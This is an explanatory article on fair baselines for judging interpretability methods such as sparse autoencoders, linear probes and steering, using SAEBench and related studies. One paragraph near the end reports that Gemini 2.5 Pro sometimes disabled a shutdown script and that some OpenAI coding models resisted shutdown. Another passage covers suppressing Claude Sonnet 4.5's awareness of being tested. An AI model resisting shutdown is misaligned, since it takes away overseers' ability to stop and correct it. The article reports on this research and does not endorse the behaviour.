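# Choosing fair baselines for interpretability methods on downstream tasks

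## What is compared, and what a baseline is for

Interpretability researchers study how trained machine-learning models, especially large language models, work internally. They build methods for reading a model's computations, and some for altering them. Increasingly, they judge these methods on downstream tasks, which are tasks that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A baseline is another method, often a simpler one, that researchers run on the same task to see whether the new method scores better or worse.

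Much of the argument over baselines in 2025 and 2026 is about whether methods that need less compute, such as linear probes, can do the same job as sparse autoencoders, which learn from unlabelled data. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are both trained on a model's activations.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer reads the token's running list and adds its own output to it. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. An activation reflects only its token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of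 metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. Researchers therefore often read the activation at the last token of a text.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training small linear classifiers on the activations of a finished network, without changing the network itself. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the model. Their networks sorted images. For a yes-or-no question about a text, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

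$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $\hat p$ reads as a probability that the answer is yes. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts, marks each one $y=1$ (harmful, say) or $y=0$, runs the model on them, and then chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

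$$-\left[\,y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\right],$$

a penalty that grows as $\hat p$ moves towards the wrong answer. On Gemma-2-2B that means fitting 2,305 numbers, and the fitting problem has no false bottoms in which the search could get stuck. A "dense" probe, like this one, uses every dimension of the activation. It needs labelled examples, and it can find only the concept that the labels mark out.

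### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. The motive for it is that single units inside a network are hard to make sense of. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one unit of a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. This works only if few concepts are present at any one time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from that list:

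$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_j$ is a direction, a column of the decoder's weights, and together the directions form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of $z$ to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Later designs replace the penalty with other ways of limiting how many entries are active; the TopK design, for instance, simply keeps a fixed number of the largest. In a typical configuration for Gemma-2-2B the dictionary has 73,728 entries, of which between 80 and 320 are active on a given token.

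Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. Latents come out of training without names, and there are far too many to name by hand. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the standard automatic procedure, in which one language model writes a short label for a latent and a second model, given only that label, predicts whether the latent will be active on unseen text. More accurate predictions indicate a better label. A label is therefore a hypothesis, and even a good one has exceptions. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that they labelled as Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and only 25% where it was barely active. The latent also missed some occurrences of the Arabic prefix for "the", which a different latent picked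 up.

Researchers can also use latents as inputs to a classifier, called an SAE probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) averaged each latent over the positive training texts and over the negative ones, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference, and fitted a logistic regression to them. Although the SAE is unsupervised, fitting the probe requires labeled texts.

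### Steering and AUROC

Probes and SAEs both produce directions, and a researcher can write along a direction as well as read from it. Changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs is called steering. In the simplest version the researcher adds a multiple of some direction $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha w$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. With an SAE one can instead clamp a latent, that is, fix $z_j$ at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen decode the edited list and then add back the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. A line of algebra reduces this to

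$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j,$$

so clamping is also the addition of a direction, in an amount that depends on how active the latent already was. Bricken and colleagues clamped their Arabic-script latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of the numbers from one to ten, and the changed continuations supported the label.

A human or machine has to judge steered text, but detection can be scored against known labels. The usual measure for detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. The following example uses four invented requests and an invented detector of harmful requests.

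| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open my neighbour's lock without a key | yes | 0.9 |
| Write a convincing fake invoice | yes | 0.4 |
| Kill a frozen process on my laptop | no | 0.6 |
| Suggest a recipe for lentil soup | no | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair a harmful request with a harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in three of them, and in the fourth the fake invoice scores lower than the frozen process, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off for flagging a request, but accuracy does. Here, a cut-off of 0.5 gets two requests right and a cut-off of 0.3 gets three.

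### Why researchers turned to downstream tasks

We can't test an SAE by comparing its dictionary with the concepts the model really uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Bricken and colleagues (2023) looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test error does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on reading the latents by eye and on a few rough indicators. In *SAGE* (2024), Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues still called the lack of ground truth a central problem of the field.

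Without it, researchers compared SAEs largely on how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. That is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything. A footnote to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could give every possible activation its own latent, and so reconstruct perfectly while having no structure.

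In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a gap between reconstruction and recovery in a much less contrived setting. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained SAEs of exactly the right size and sparsity on them. Some directions occurred often and most rarely, as seems to be the case in real models. All four SAE designs they tried captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other designs almost none. Real activations may well be organised differently, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. The experiment still weakens the inference that an SAE has found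 the right concepts because it reconstructs well, since that inference failed even where the superposition hypothesis held by construction.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that if SAEs improve understanding of models, the improvement should show up on some real task that is hard to fake. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had worked extensively on SAEs, reasoned similarly in 2025. They were unsure that a single true set of concepts exists inside a model. They thought an imperfect tool could still be worth having if it let people do something useful, and that a tool with a great future should already make something new possible. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might plausibly have an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts disguised by tricks absent from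 the training data. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Dense probes outperformed the SAEs on that task, and other teams reported similarly disappointing results in 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later argued more generally for anchoring research in proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for safety goals that nobody can yet measure directly.

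*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates a method's usefulness from three other properties: whether it recovers the structure it is looking for, whether its descriptions of features predict anything, and whether its explanations match the computation the model actually performs. A downstream score is direct evidence of usefulness but only weak evidence of the other three. For example, a latent can work well for steering even if the explanation of it is wrong.

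### What a score means without a baseline

Suppose a team trains an SAE probe to flag prompts asking for help with fraud, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on prompts it has not seen. A logistic regression on word counts alone, which doesn't use the language model, reaches 0.91. The most likely explanation is that the fraudulent prompts in this dataset use a recognisable vocabulary, so nearly any method would have done well. The 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's concept of fraud. The SAE may have added 0.01, which could easily be chance. If the word counts had reached only 0.60, the same 0.92 would have shown that the activations contain a good deal of information that the vocabulary does not. Even then, the SAE might not have helped, because a dense probe on the same activations might have reached 0.95.

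Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for reading handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2%, merely because the digits had passed through layers of random weights. Anyone who saw only the 2% would probably have attributed it to training.

A baseline serves this purpose only if the comparison is fair. A comparison is unfair when the result depends on something other than the merits of the methods, for example because an obvious rival is missing or because one side has more labelled examples, tuning, computing power, access to the text or the model's internals, or researchers' time. The unfairness can favour either side. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues describe how SAE probes that used every token of a text at first did well against baselines that read only the last token. Much of the gain disappeared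 once they built a baseline that also used every token. In the DeepMind study, the SAEs were at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before the final comparison. The dense probes therefore trained on data that the SAEs had helped to clean. The team acknowledged that this slightly disadvantaged the SAEs, though they thought that with more time they could have found the same flaws by other means.

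## Choosing which comparison methods a claim requires

A comparison that omits an obvious rival method can mislead even if it is fair in every other respect. Which rivals are obvious depends on the claim. Researchers might use an SAE probe's score to support the claim that their SAE is better than another, that SAEs beat other ways of using activations, that using a model's internals works better than not using them, or that practitioners should add the method to their toolkit. Each claim requires different comparisons, and it is easy to test one claim and then state another.

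### Four claims and their opponents

To show that one SAE is better than another, researchers need to compare only SAEs. Smith and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of harmful prompts. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained without chatbot replies, on real conversations. The best single latent in the fine-tuned SAEs detected harmful intent much better than the best one in the originals, but still did worse than the dense probe. If the team had published only the SAE scores, the reported improvement would have been real, but readers could not have told whether to use an SAE for the task.

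The claim that SAEs beat other white-box methods (those that use a model's internals) requires comparison with methods that have the same access to activations, such as dense probes, single units of the network, or directions computed from raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse one such comparison, from a benchmark on steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a chosen language. A direction computed by averaging raw activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same recipe applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. However, the two results came from different layers, 20 and 25, and SAEs were available for only some layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore attribute the higher score to the raw-activation pipeline as a whole and leave open whether the SAE's dictionary caused the gap.

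A claim that looking inside a model works better than not looking requires baselines that don't use the model's activations. Beating a linear probe is no evidence for this claim, because the probe uses activations too. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Sam Marks considers a technique that uses a model's internals and some data about honesty to make the model more honest. He would compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting examples from the data into the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on the data. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect activations.

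A method can deserve a place in the toolkit without winning on average. What matters is how much the best available score improves once the method is an option. If $T$ is the existing set of tools, $m$ the new method and $s_t$ the test score on task $t$, the gain over $n$ tasks is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[s_t(\text{best of } T\cup\{m\}) - s_t(\text{best of } T)\Big].$$

"Best" here means the method with the highest score on validation data, a set of labelled examples kept apart from both training and test. If researchers picked the best method by its test score, $\Delta$ could never be negative, and a useless method would seem to help whenever it got lucky. In an invented example, the existing methods have AUROCs of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 on three tasks, and the new method has 0.82, 0.72 and 0.80. The new method loses on two tasks and on average (0.78 against 0.80), but adding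 it raises the average to 0.83 if the better method on each task also has the higher validation score. Smith and colleagues had a similar standard in mind, since they would have taken it as a good sign if SAEs had come close to the baselines while working in a substantially different way.

### Rivals for each kind of task

The table lists the minimum baselines for five kinds of task. Token deletion means removing the words that reveal the answer and training on what remains. The difference of means is the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones. Few-shot fine-tuning means training the model further on a small number of examples. Black-box querying means putting many questions to a model and reading only its answers. The probe and the difference of means use activations, so comparing an SAE with them tests whether it beats other white-box methods. Comparing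 it with the methods in the remaining columns tests whether using the model's internals helps at all.

| Task | Word counts or token deletion | Linear probe | Difference of means | Prompting a model | Few-shot fine-tuning | Black-box querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept in text | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Steering a model's output | no | optional | yes | yes | yes | no |
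| Removing a behaviour | if it comes from data one can edit | optional | yes | yes | yes | to check that it has gone |
| Finding a hidden fact | as a text search, if one has the training data | if labelled examples exist | if labelled examples exist | yes | no | yes |
| Explaining a dataset | yes | yes | optional | yes | no | no |

As the hypothetical fraud detector illustrated, a comparison without word counts or a linear probe can hide that the vocabulary, or the raw activation, was already enough. Marks encountered the vocabulary problem with SHIFT, his method for stopping a profession classifier from relying on gender. He learned that deleting the gendered words from the texts worked about as well. The linear probe also matters when the task is to explain a dataset, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose spurious patterns in training data.

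A probe does not make the difference of means redundant. Suppose an activation has just two numbers,

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n,$$

where $y$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and $n$ is noise with an average of zero. The ideal probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. The difference of means is $(1,0)$. The probe is the better detector. But anyone who steers along the probe's direction also pushes $x_2$ down, although harmfulness has no effect on $x_2$. This may be part of what lies behind a report from one researcher, in a comment on the DeepMind study, that probes classified very well but their directions were no use for steering, while differences of class means did well at both. Omitting the difference of means can therefore make a weak steering method look strong.

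Very little data may be enough to find such a direction. Anthropic researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, the method that worked best of those tried, including SAEs, used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

If researchers leave out prompting, they may miss that the model would have done the task on request. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), Marks notes that many teams have built classifiers of true and false statements, and that in every case he knew of, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. Leaving out fine-tuning hides the possibility that the result came from the labelled data rather than the interpretability method. Marks gives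 the example of a steering vector for flattery built from demonstrations of flattery. He thinks interpretability is unlikely to win there, because ordinary training is very good at turning demonstrations into behaviour. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning beat SAE steering. When the task is to uncover a fact the model is hiding, black-box querying is the most important baseline to include, because the model might have revealed the fact under persistent or indirect questions.

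### Whether a probe is an interpretability method

The linear probe is the most common comparison method in the table, but researchers disagree about whether it is an interpretability method. In an exchange with Nanda about the DeepMind results, Marks argued that a probe used only as a classifier should count as a non-interpretability baseline, because he defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation". A dense probe for harmful requests turns activations into a score, and nobody needs to know what its thousands of weights mean to use it. Marks accepts, however, that studying the probe's direction to find out what is wrong with a dataset is arguably interpretability.

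Probes do use a model's internals, so people with access only to its inputs and outputs can't train them. Google DeepMind sorts methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether their purpose is to understand the model. Mechanistic interpretability meets both criteria. Probes for monitoring and vectors for steering use internals for other purposes, so the team files them under "model internals". Reading a model's written reasoning aims to understand the model without using its internals. The team now considers all three part of its work. The two camps therefore describe probes in nearly the same way, but they disagree about whether a probe's successes are successes for the field.

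Suppose a dense probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on some task, an SAE probe 0.93 and a prompted model 0.85. Without access to the activations, performance would drop to 0.85. Classifying the dense probe as a non-interpretability method could hide this and lead someone to conclude wrongly that the task didn't require looking inside the model. The reply to Marks is therefore right about the value of access to internals, but Marks is right about the value of human understanding, because nobody understood anything in reaching 0.97.

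By Marks's definition, the SAE probes that Kantamneni and colleagues tested aren't an interpretability method either, because a numerical rule chose their latents and nobody had to read a label. The comparison is therefore between two classifiers that differ in their inputs. Marks comes close to this view himself. He objects to experiments that use an SAE only to restrict a probe to a few latents, but accepts as fair those in which a person reads the latents and decides which to keep. So the fact that automatic SAE probes lost in 2025 is poor evidence about whether human understanding helps, though it is still good evidence that people can detect harmful intent without it.

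The definition is broader than it may seem. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay hosted by Stanford University, lists cases in which interpretability led to better systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's output to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, later led to better designs for a different family of language models. In cases like these, people built on what they had learnt about how networks compute. Comparing an SAE with a probe on one task would miss this kind of benefit, because the resulting system need not contain any interpretability method.

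Authors can avoid most of the argument by stating whether each method uses activations, a trained dictionary, labels, or a person's reading of the latents. Readers can then see which of these inputs differed between the methods. The label "interpretability" gives them no further information about the result.

### Two readings of a strong baseline

When a simple method matches an SAE, Marks sees two possible lessons. One is that the task was easier than people had thought, which makes the SAE's earlier success weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that interpretability can beat the alternatives on fewer tasks, which makes the whole field less important.

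The easier-task reading is a matter of how much evidence a success provides. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an SAE that has found the right concepts scores well on a task 90% of the time. On a hard task, an SAE that has found the wrong ones scores well only 10% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should become 90% confident after a good score:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1}=0.90.$$

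Then a word count does just as well. The task was easy, so an SAE with the wrong concepts would have scored well perhaps 80% of the time. The same good score now justifies only $0.9/(0.9+0.8)\approx 0.53$ confidence that the SAE has the right concepts, barely better than even odds.

When a baseline does well against an interpretability method, the result may suggest that interpretability is less necessary or that another interpretability technique deserves the credit, depending on the kind of baseline. Marks's team ran an auditing game in which investigators looked for a hidden property of a model, and searching the training data by meaning proved a good baseline. Marks takes this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is less necessary, since the search doesn't use the model's internals. When linear probes exposed the spurious patterns that SAEs had found, he thought this mostly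 shifted credit from SAEs to another interpretability technique. When an ordinary classifier beats an SAE, he almost always takes it as a sign that interpretability as a whole is less necessary, and he criticised the DeepMind team for presenting such a result as a limitation of SAEs in particular.

Nanda disagreed. He answered that people want to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs. He would have been content with a score slightly below the probe's, but the gap was large enough that he thought the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He allowed that harmful intent might not be a single concept inside the model. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE would lack a latent for it, and the gap would be weak evidence about the SAE's quality. The gap would still support the claim about the toolkit, because it would be a reason not to choose an SAE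 for that job.

How much one loss counts against interpretability also depends on how researchers chose the task. Marks thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with detecting harmful intent. If he is right, a loss there is weak evidence about the tasks where interpretability might do better than other methods. A loss on a task that interpretability researchers had picked as their best case would count more against it. One member of the DeepMind team agreed with both points but expected the second to become outdated, because black-box methods can answer many questions about why today's models do something, and this may not be true of later models.

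### How far to look for rivals

People disagree about when to stop adding baselines. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks distinguishes a "fair fight", in which the baselines work under the same restrictions as the new method, from a contest with "no holds barred", in which they can use anything a competent person would try, including collecting better data. SHIFT's task forbids examples that separate gender from profession, and Marks admits that SHIFT would lose to simply collecting such examples. He considers the fair fight enough to show that an insight is real. It isn't enough for a practitioner who is free to collect data, so the claim about the toolkit needs the unrestricted comparison.

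Marks holds that even in a fair comparison, a method must beat the best existing baseline, including any its inventors have never heard of. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he goes further and counts the best method that conventional machine learning could produce for the task, even if nobody has built it yet. Nobody can be certain of meeting that standard, but it means that a win over weak baselines is provisional and that inventors should look for a simple method that beats theirs before somebody else finds one.

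A Google DeepMind team recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning before anything elaborate, and inventing new methods only after the standard ones have failed. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it complied every time, and they stopped there without using any white-box method. Palisade, a research group, later saw some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the finding does not hold for every model. Which methods count as simple also varies by team, since a team that already has the trained tools for a complicated analysis can run it with little effort.

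Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) make similar recommendations for SAEs. For a known target, they would start with a well-tuned probe given the same number of labels. For control, they would test directions in the raw activations before training a dictionary. They find SAEs more compelling when one set of latents serves many questions. To show where a gain comes from, they propose an experiment that pairs each dictionary with each rule for selecting latents and each way of intervening, and includes dense probes and raw directions with equal labels and tuning.

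Some interpretability research claims to understand a model without offering a method. For such claims, Google DeepMind mainly asks for predictions that could fail and considers comparisons with rival methods less important. Its example is a project on what training in step-by-step reasoning adds to a model. The researchers suspected that the original model could already backtrack from a mistake but didn't do so at the right times. They had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking now and then, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Judging this result requires baselines for the combined system, but the researchers don't need to show that the statistic that first prompted the idea was better than other statistics.

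Critics think even this gives measurement too much weight. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people can't keep separate scores for understanding and performance, because the performance metric crowds out the other. Claims to understanding still need their own baselines, though the worry is reasonable where a young method gives real insight and loses to a prompt on every benchmark. Marks's favourite illustration is a case where the missing baseline would have been easy to run. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, such as the outline, eye and beak of a bird. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, and the maps looked just as convincing.

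## Comparisons inside the sparse-autoencoder family and against outside methods

Most researchers who propose a new SAE design compare it with older ones. Such a comparison can show real progress without showing whether any of the SAEs is worth using, as with the SAEs that Smith and colleagues fine-tuned.

Suppose a team wants to detect requests for help with fraud and builds a probe on each of three successive SAE designs, A, B and C. It also tries a dense probe and an SAE with random weights. The numbers are invented.

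| Method | AUROC | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random weights | 0.78 | 0 |
| SAE A | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| SAE B | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| SAE C | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Dense probe | 0.96 | 1 |

The last column is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{probe}} - s_{\text{random}}},$$

so 0 means no better than random weights and 1 means as good as the probe. The team could truthfully report that each new design beat the one before. Someone who already has the dense probe would still gain nothing on this task by adding C. If the dense probe had scored 0.85 instead, B and C would have beaten it, and the ranking of the three SAEs would have been exactly the same. The ranking is therefore no evidence about which of these two situations the team is in.

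### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, now the standard suite for ranking SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, using the same data in the same order for each, and scored them on eight metrics.

| Metric | What researchers measure | What they score it against |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | 0 is an activation set to zero, 1 is the original activation |
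| Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model predicts, from a latent's label, which texts activate it | Single network units, principal components and raw activation dimensions |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe on the best 1, 2 or 5 latents, over 35 yes-or-no tasks | A probe on the same number of raw activation dimensions |
| Feature absorption | How much of a concept, such as "starts with S", has leaked from its main latents into others | A supervised probe that marks the concept's true direction |
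| RAVEL (causal editing) | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone | A supervised method that scores 0.87 |
| Unlearning | How far suppressing latents lowers accuracy on hazardous biology questions | Accuracy on unrelated questions, which must stay above 99% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing latents cures a biased probe | The biased probe is 0, a probe trained on the right concept is 1 |
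| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one class's latents damages that class's probe and no other | The same probes before the removal |

SCR is an automated version of Marks's SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe on data in which, say, every professor is male and every nurse female. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced data. The score is

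$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy at telling the professions apart and the oracle is a probe trained directly on profession. This is the same kind of rescaling as in the invented example, with a supervised probe as the ceiling.

Every chart also includes an outside method, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Karvonen and colleagues treat each direction as if it were a latent. Principal components reconstruct activations perfectly, but nearly all of them are active on every token, so the comparison on reconstruction is lopsided.

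SAEBench mostly uses supervised probes as measuring tools or upper bounds on performance. In one-latent probing, the baseline is a probe on a single raw dimension, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B, well below all the SAEs. This baseline is suitable for testing whether one latent isolates a concept better than one dimension does, but not whether an SAE is preferable to a dense probe. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tasks, which they kept so that the suite would cover a wide range of properties.

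The suite's main result was that reconstruction does not reliably predict performance on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the small ones learn broad concepts, did slightly worse than TopK at reconstruction but best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction and interpretability generally improved, but most designs became worse at separating concepts.

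### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of a good benchmark score depends on training at all. They built three baselines, each of them an SAE with one component wholly or partly fixed at random values:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction is random and never changes. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
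- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which texts activate a latent are random. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

In their summary across several designs, the best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability to the trained SAE's 0.90, 0.69 to 0.72 on one-latent probing, and 0.73 to 0.72 on causal editing. They concluded that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, and stressed that they were criticising the metrics, not judging SAEs.

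The headline figures, however, come from different baselines. These are the results at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK, a design that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. About 160 latents are active per token.

| Version | Variation explained | One-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
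| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing.

It also matters which part of the SAE a metric depends on. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. The SAE's scores on sparse probing and interpretability didn't change, because both depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Its causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn the encoder that probing depends on, so its probing score of 0.69 is weak evidence that random SAEs probe well. The frozen encoder is the better control for probing, and it scored 0.638. It also did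 much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a random starting direction has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any given concept. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ and still turn a long way towards a concept $f$ perpendicular to it:

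$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

This direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3, lowered the editing score only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can score well above chance without a trained dictionary. Chanin built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE. With five latents, it reached a probing accuracy of 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE. Its interpretability score was 0.694, against 0.790. With 16,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by luck, so 0.744 is a more realistic baseline for probing accuracy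 than 0.5.

A judge that always answers "not active" is an even simpler baseline for interpretability. In SAEBench, the judging model sees ten random texts and four that activate the latent. If the random texts don't activate it, the always-"not active" judge would be right on 10 of 14, or 0.71. The random SAE did no better. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so the same judge would score 0.5 on their test, and their 0.90 isn't directly comparable to SAEBench's scores.

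A different test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained and trained versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs on the untrained model were nearly as interpretable, but at probing they did about as badly as raw activation dimensions or worse. They scored higher on TPP, which the researchers attribute partly to the untrained model's weaker probes, and they warn against comparing TPP scores across models.

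### How reliable the rankings are

The suite has weaknesses even as a tool for ranking SAEs. Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, audited six of its evaluations by repeating each with different random seeds on the same SAE, tracking scores while SAEs were training, and using artificial activations with known concepts to see whether better SAEs scored higher.

Based on repeated evaluations, two single scores on one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be credible. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029, so a single evaluation of each could not have separated them, which is presumably why Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds. For TPP with 50 latents removed, two single scores must differ by 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094.

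SCR and TPP have a more basic fault, which appeared when SAEs were tracked during training. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs at the usual setting of ten latents.

For the artificial activations, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on data with 16,384 known concepts and measured how closely each SAE's latents matched the true directions. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order. TPP at its usual setting had almost no rank correlation with the true order (−0.03). SCR did reasonably well with ten latents removed (+0.65) but tended to rank SAEs in reverse with 500 removed (−0.64). He also built a perfect SAE by hand from the true directions, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. He recommends that researchers stop using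 both SCR and TPP. These are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led, so those two results are poor evidence for them. Their lead on RAVEL and sparse probing is more believable.

The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used 113 datasets instead of five and fitted the probes more carefully. But it too had difficulty distinguishing similar SAEs. The metrics ranked four very different SAEs in broadly similar orders (an average correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of four Matryoshka variants barely agreed (0.08). For several metrics, including ordinary one-latent probing, the best variant was different for each of three training seeds. Most design work compares SAEs this similar, so researchers may often be choosing a design by chance.

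A ranking that is correct on artificial data may not hold for real models either. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, TopK recovered far more of the true directions than the other designs. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen parts came about as close to their trained versions as other designs did. The researchers took this as a sign that TopK's advantage came from the artificial setup.

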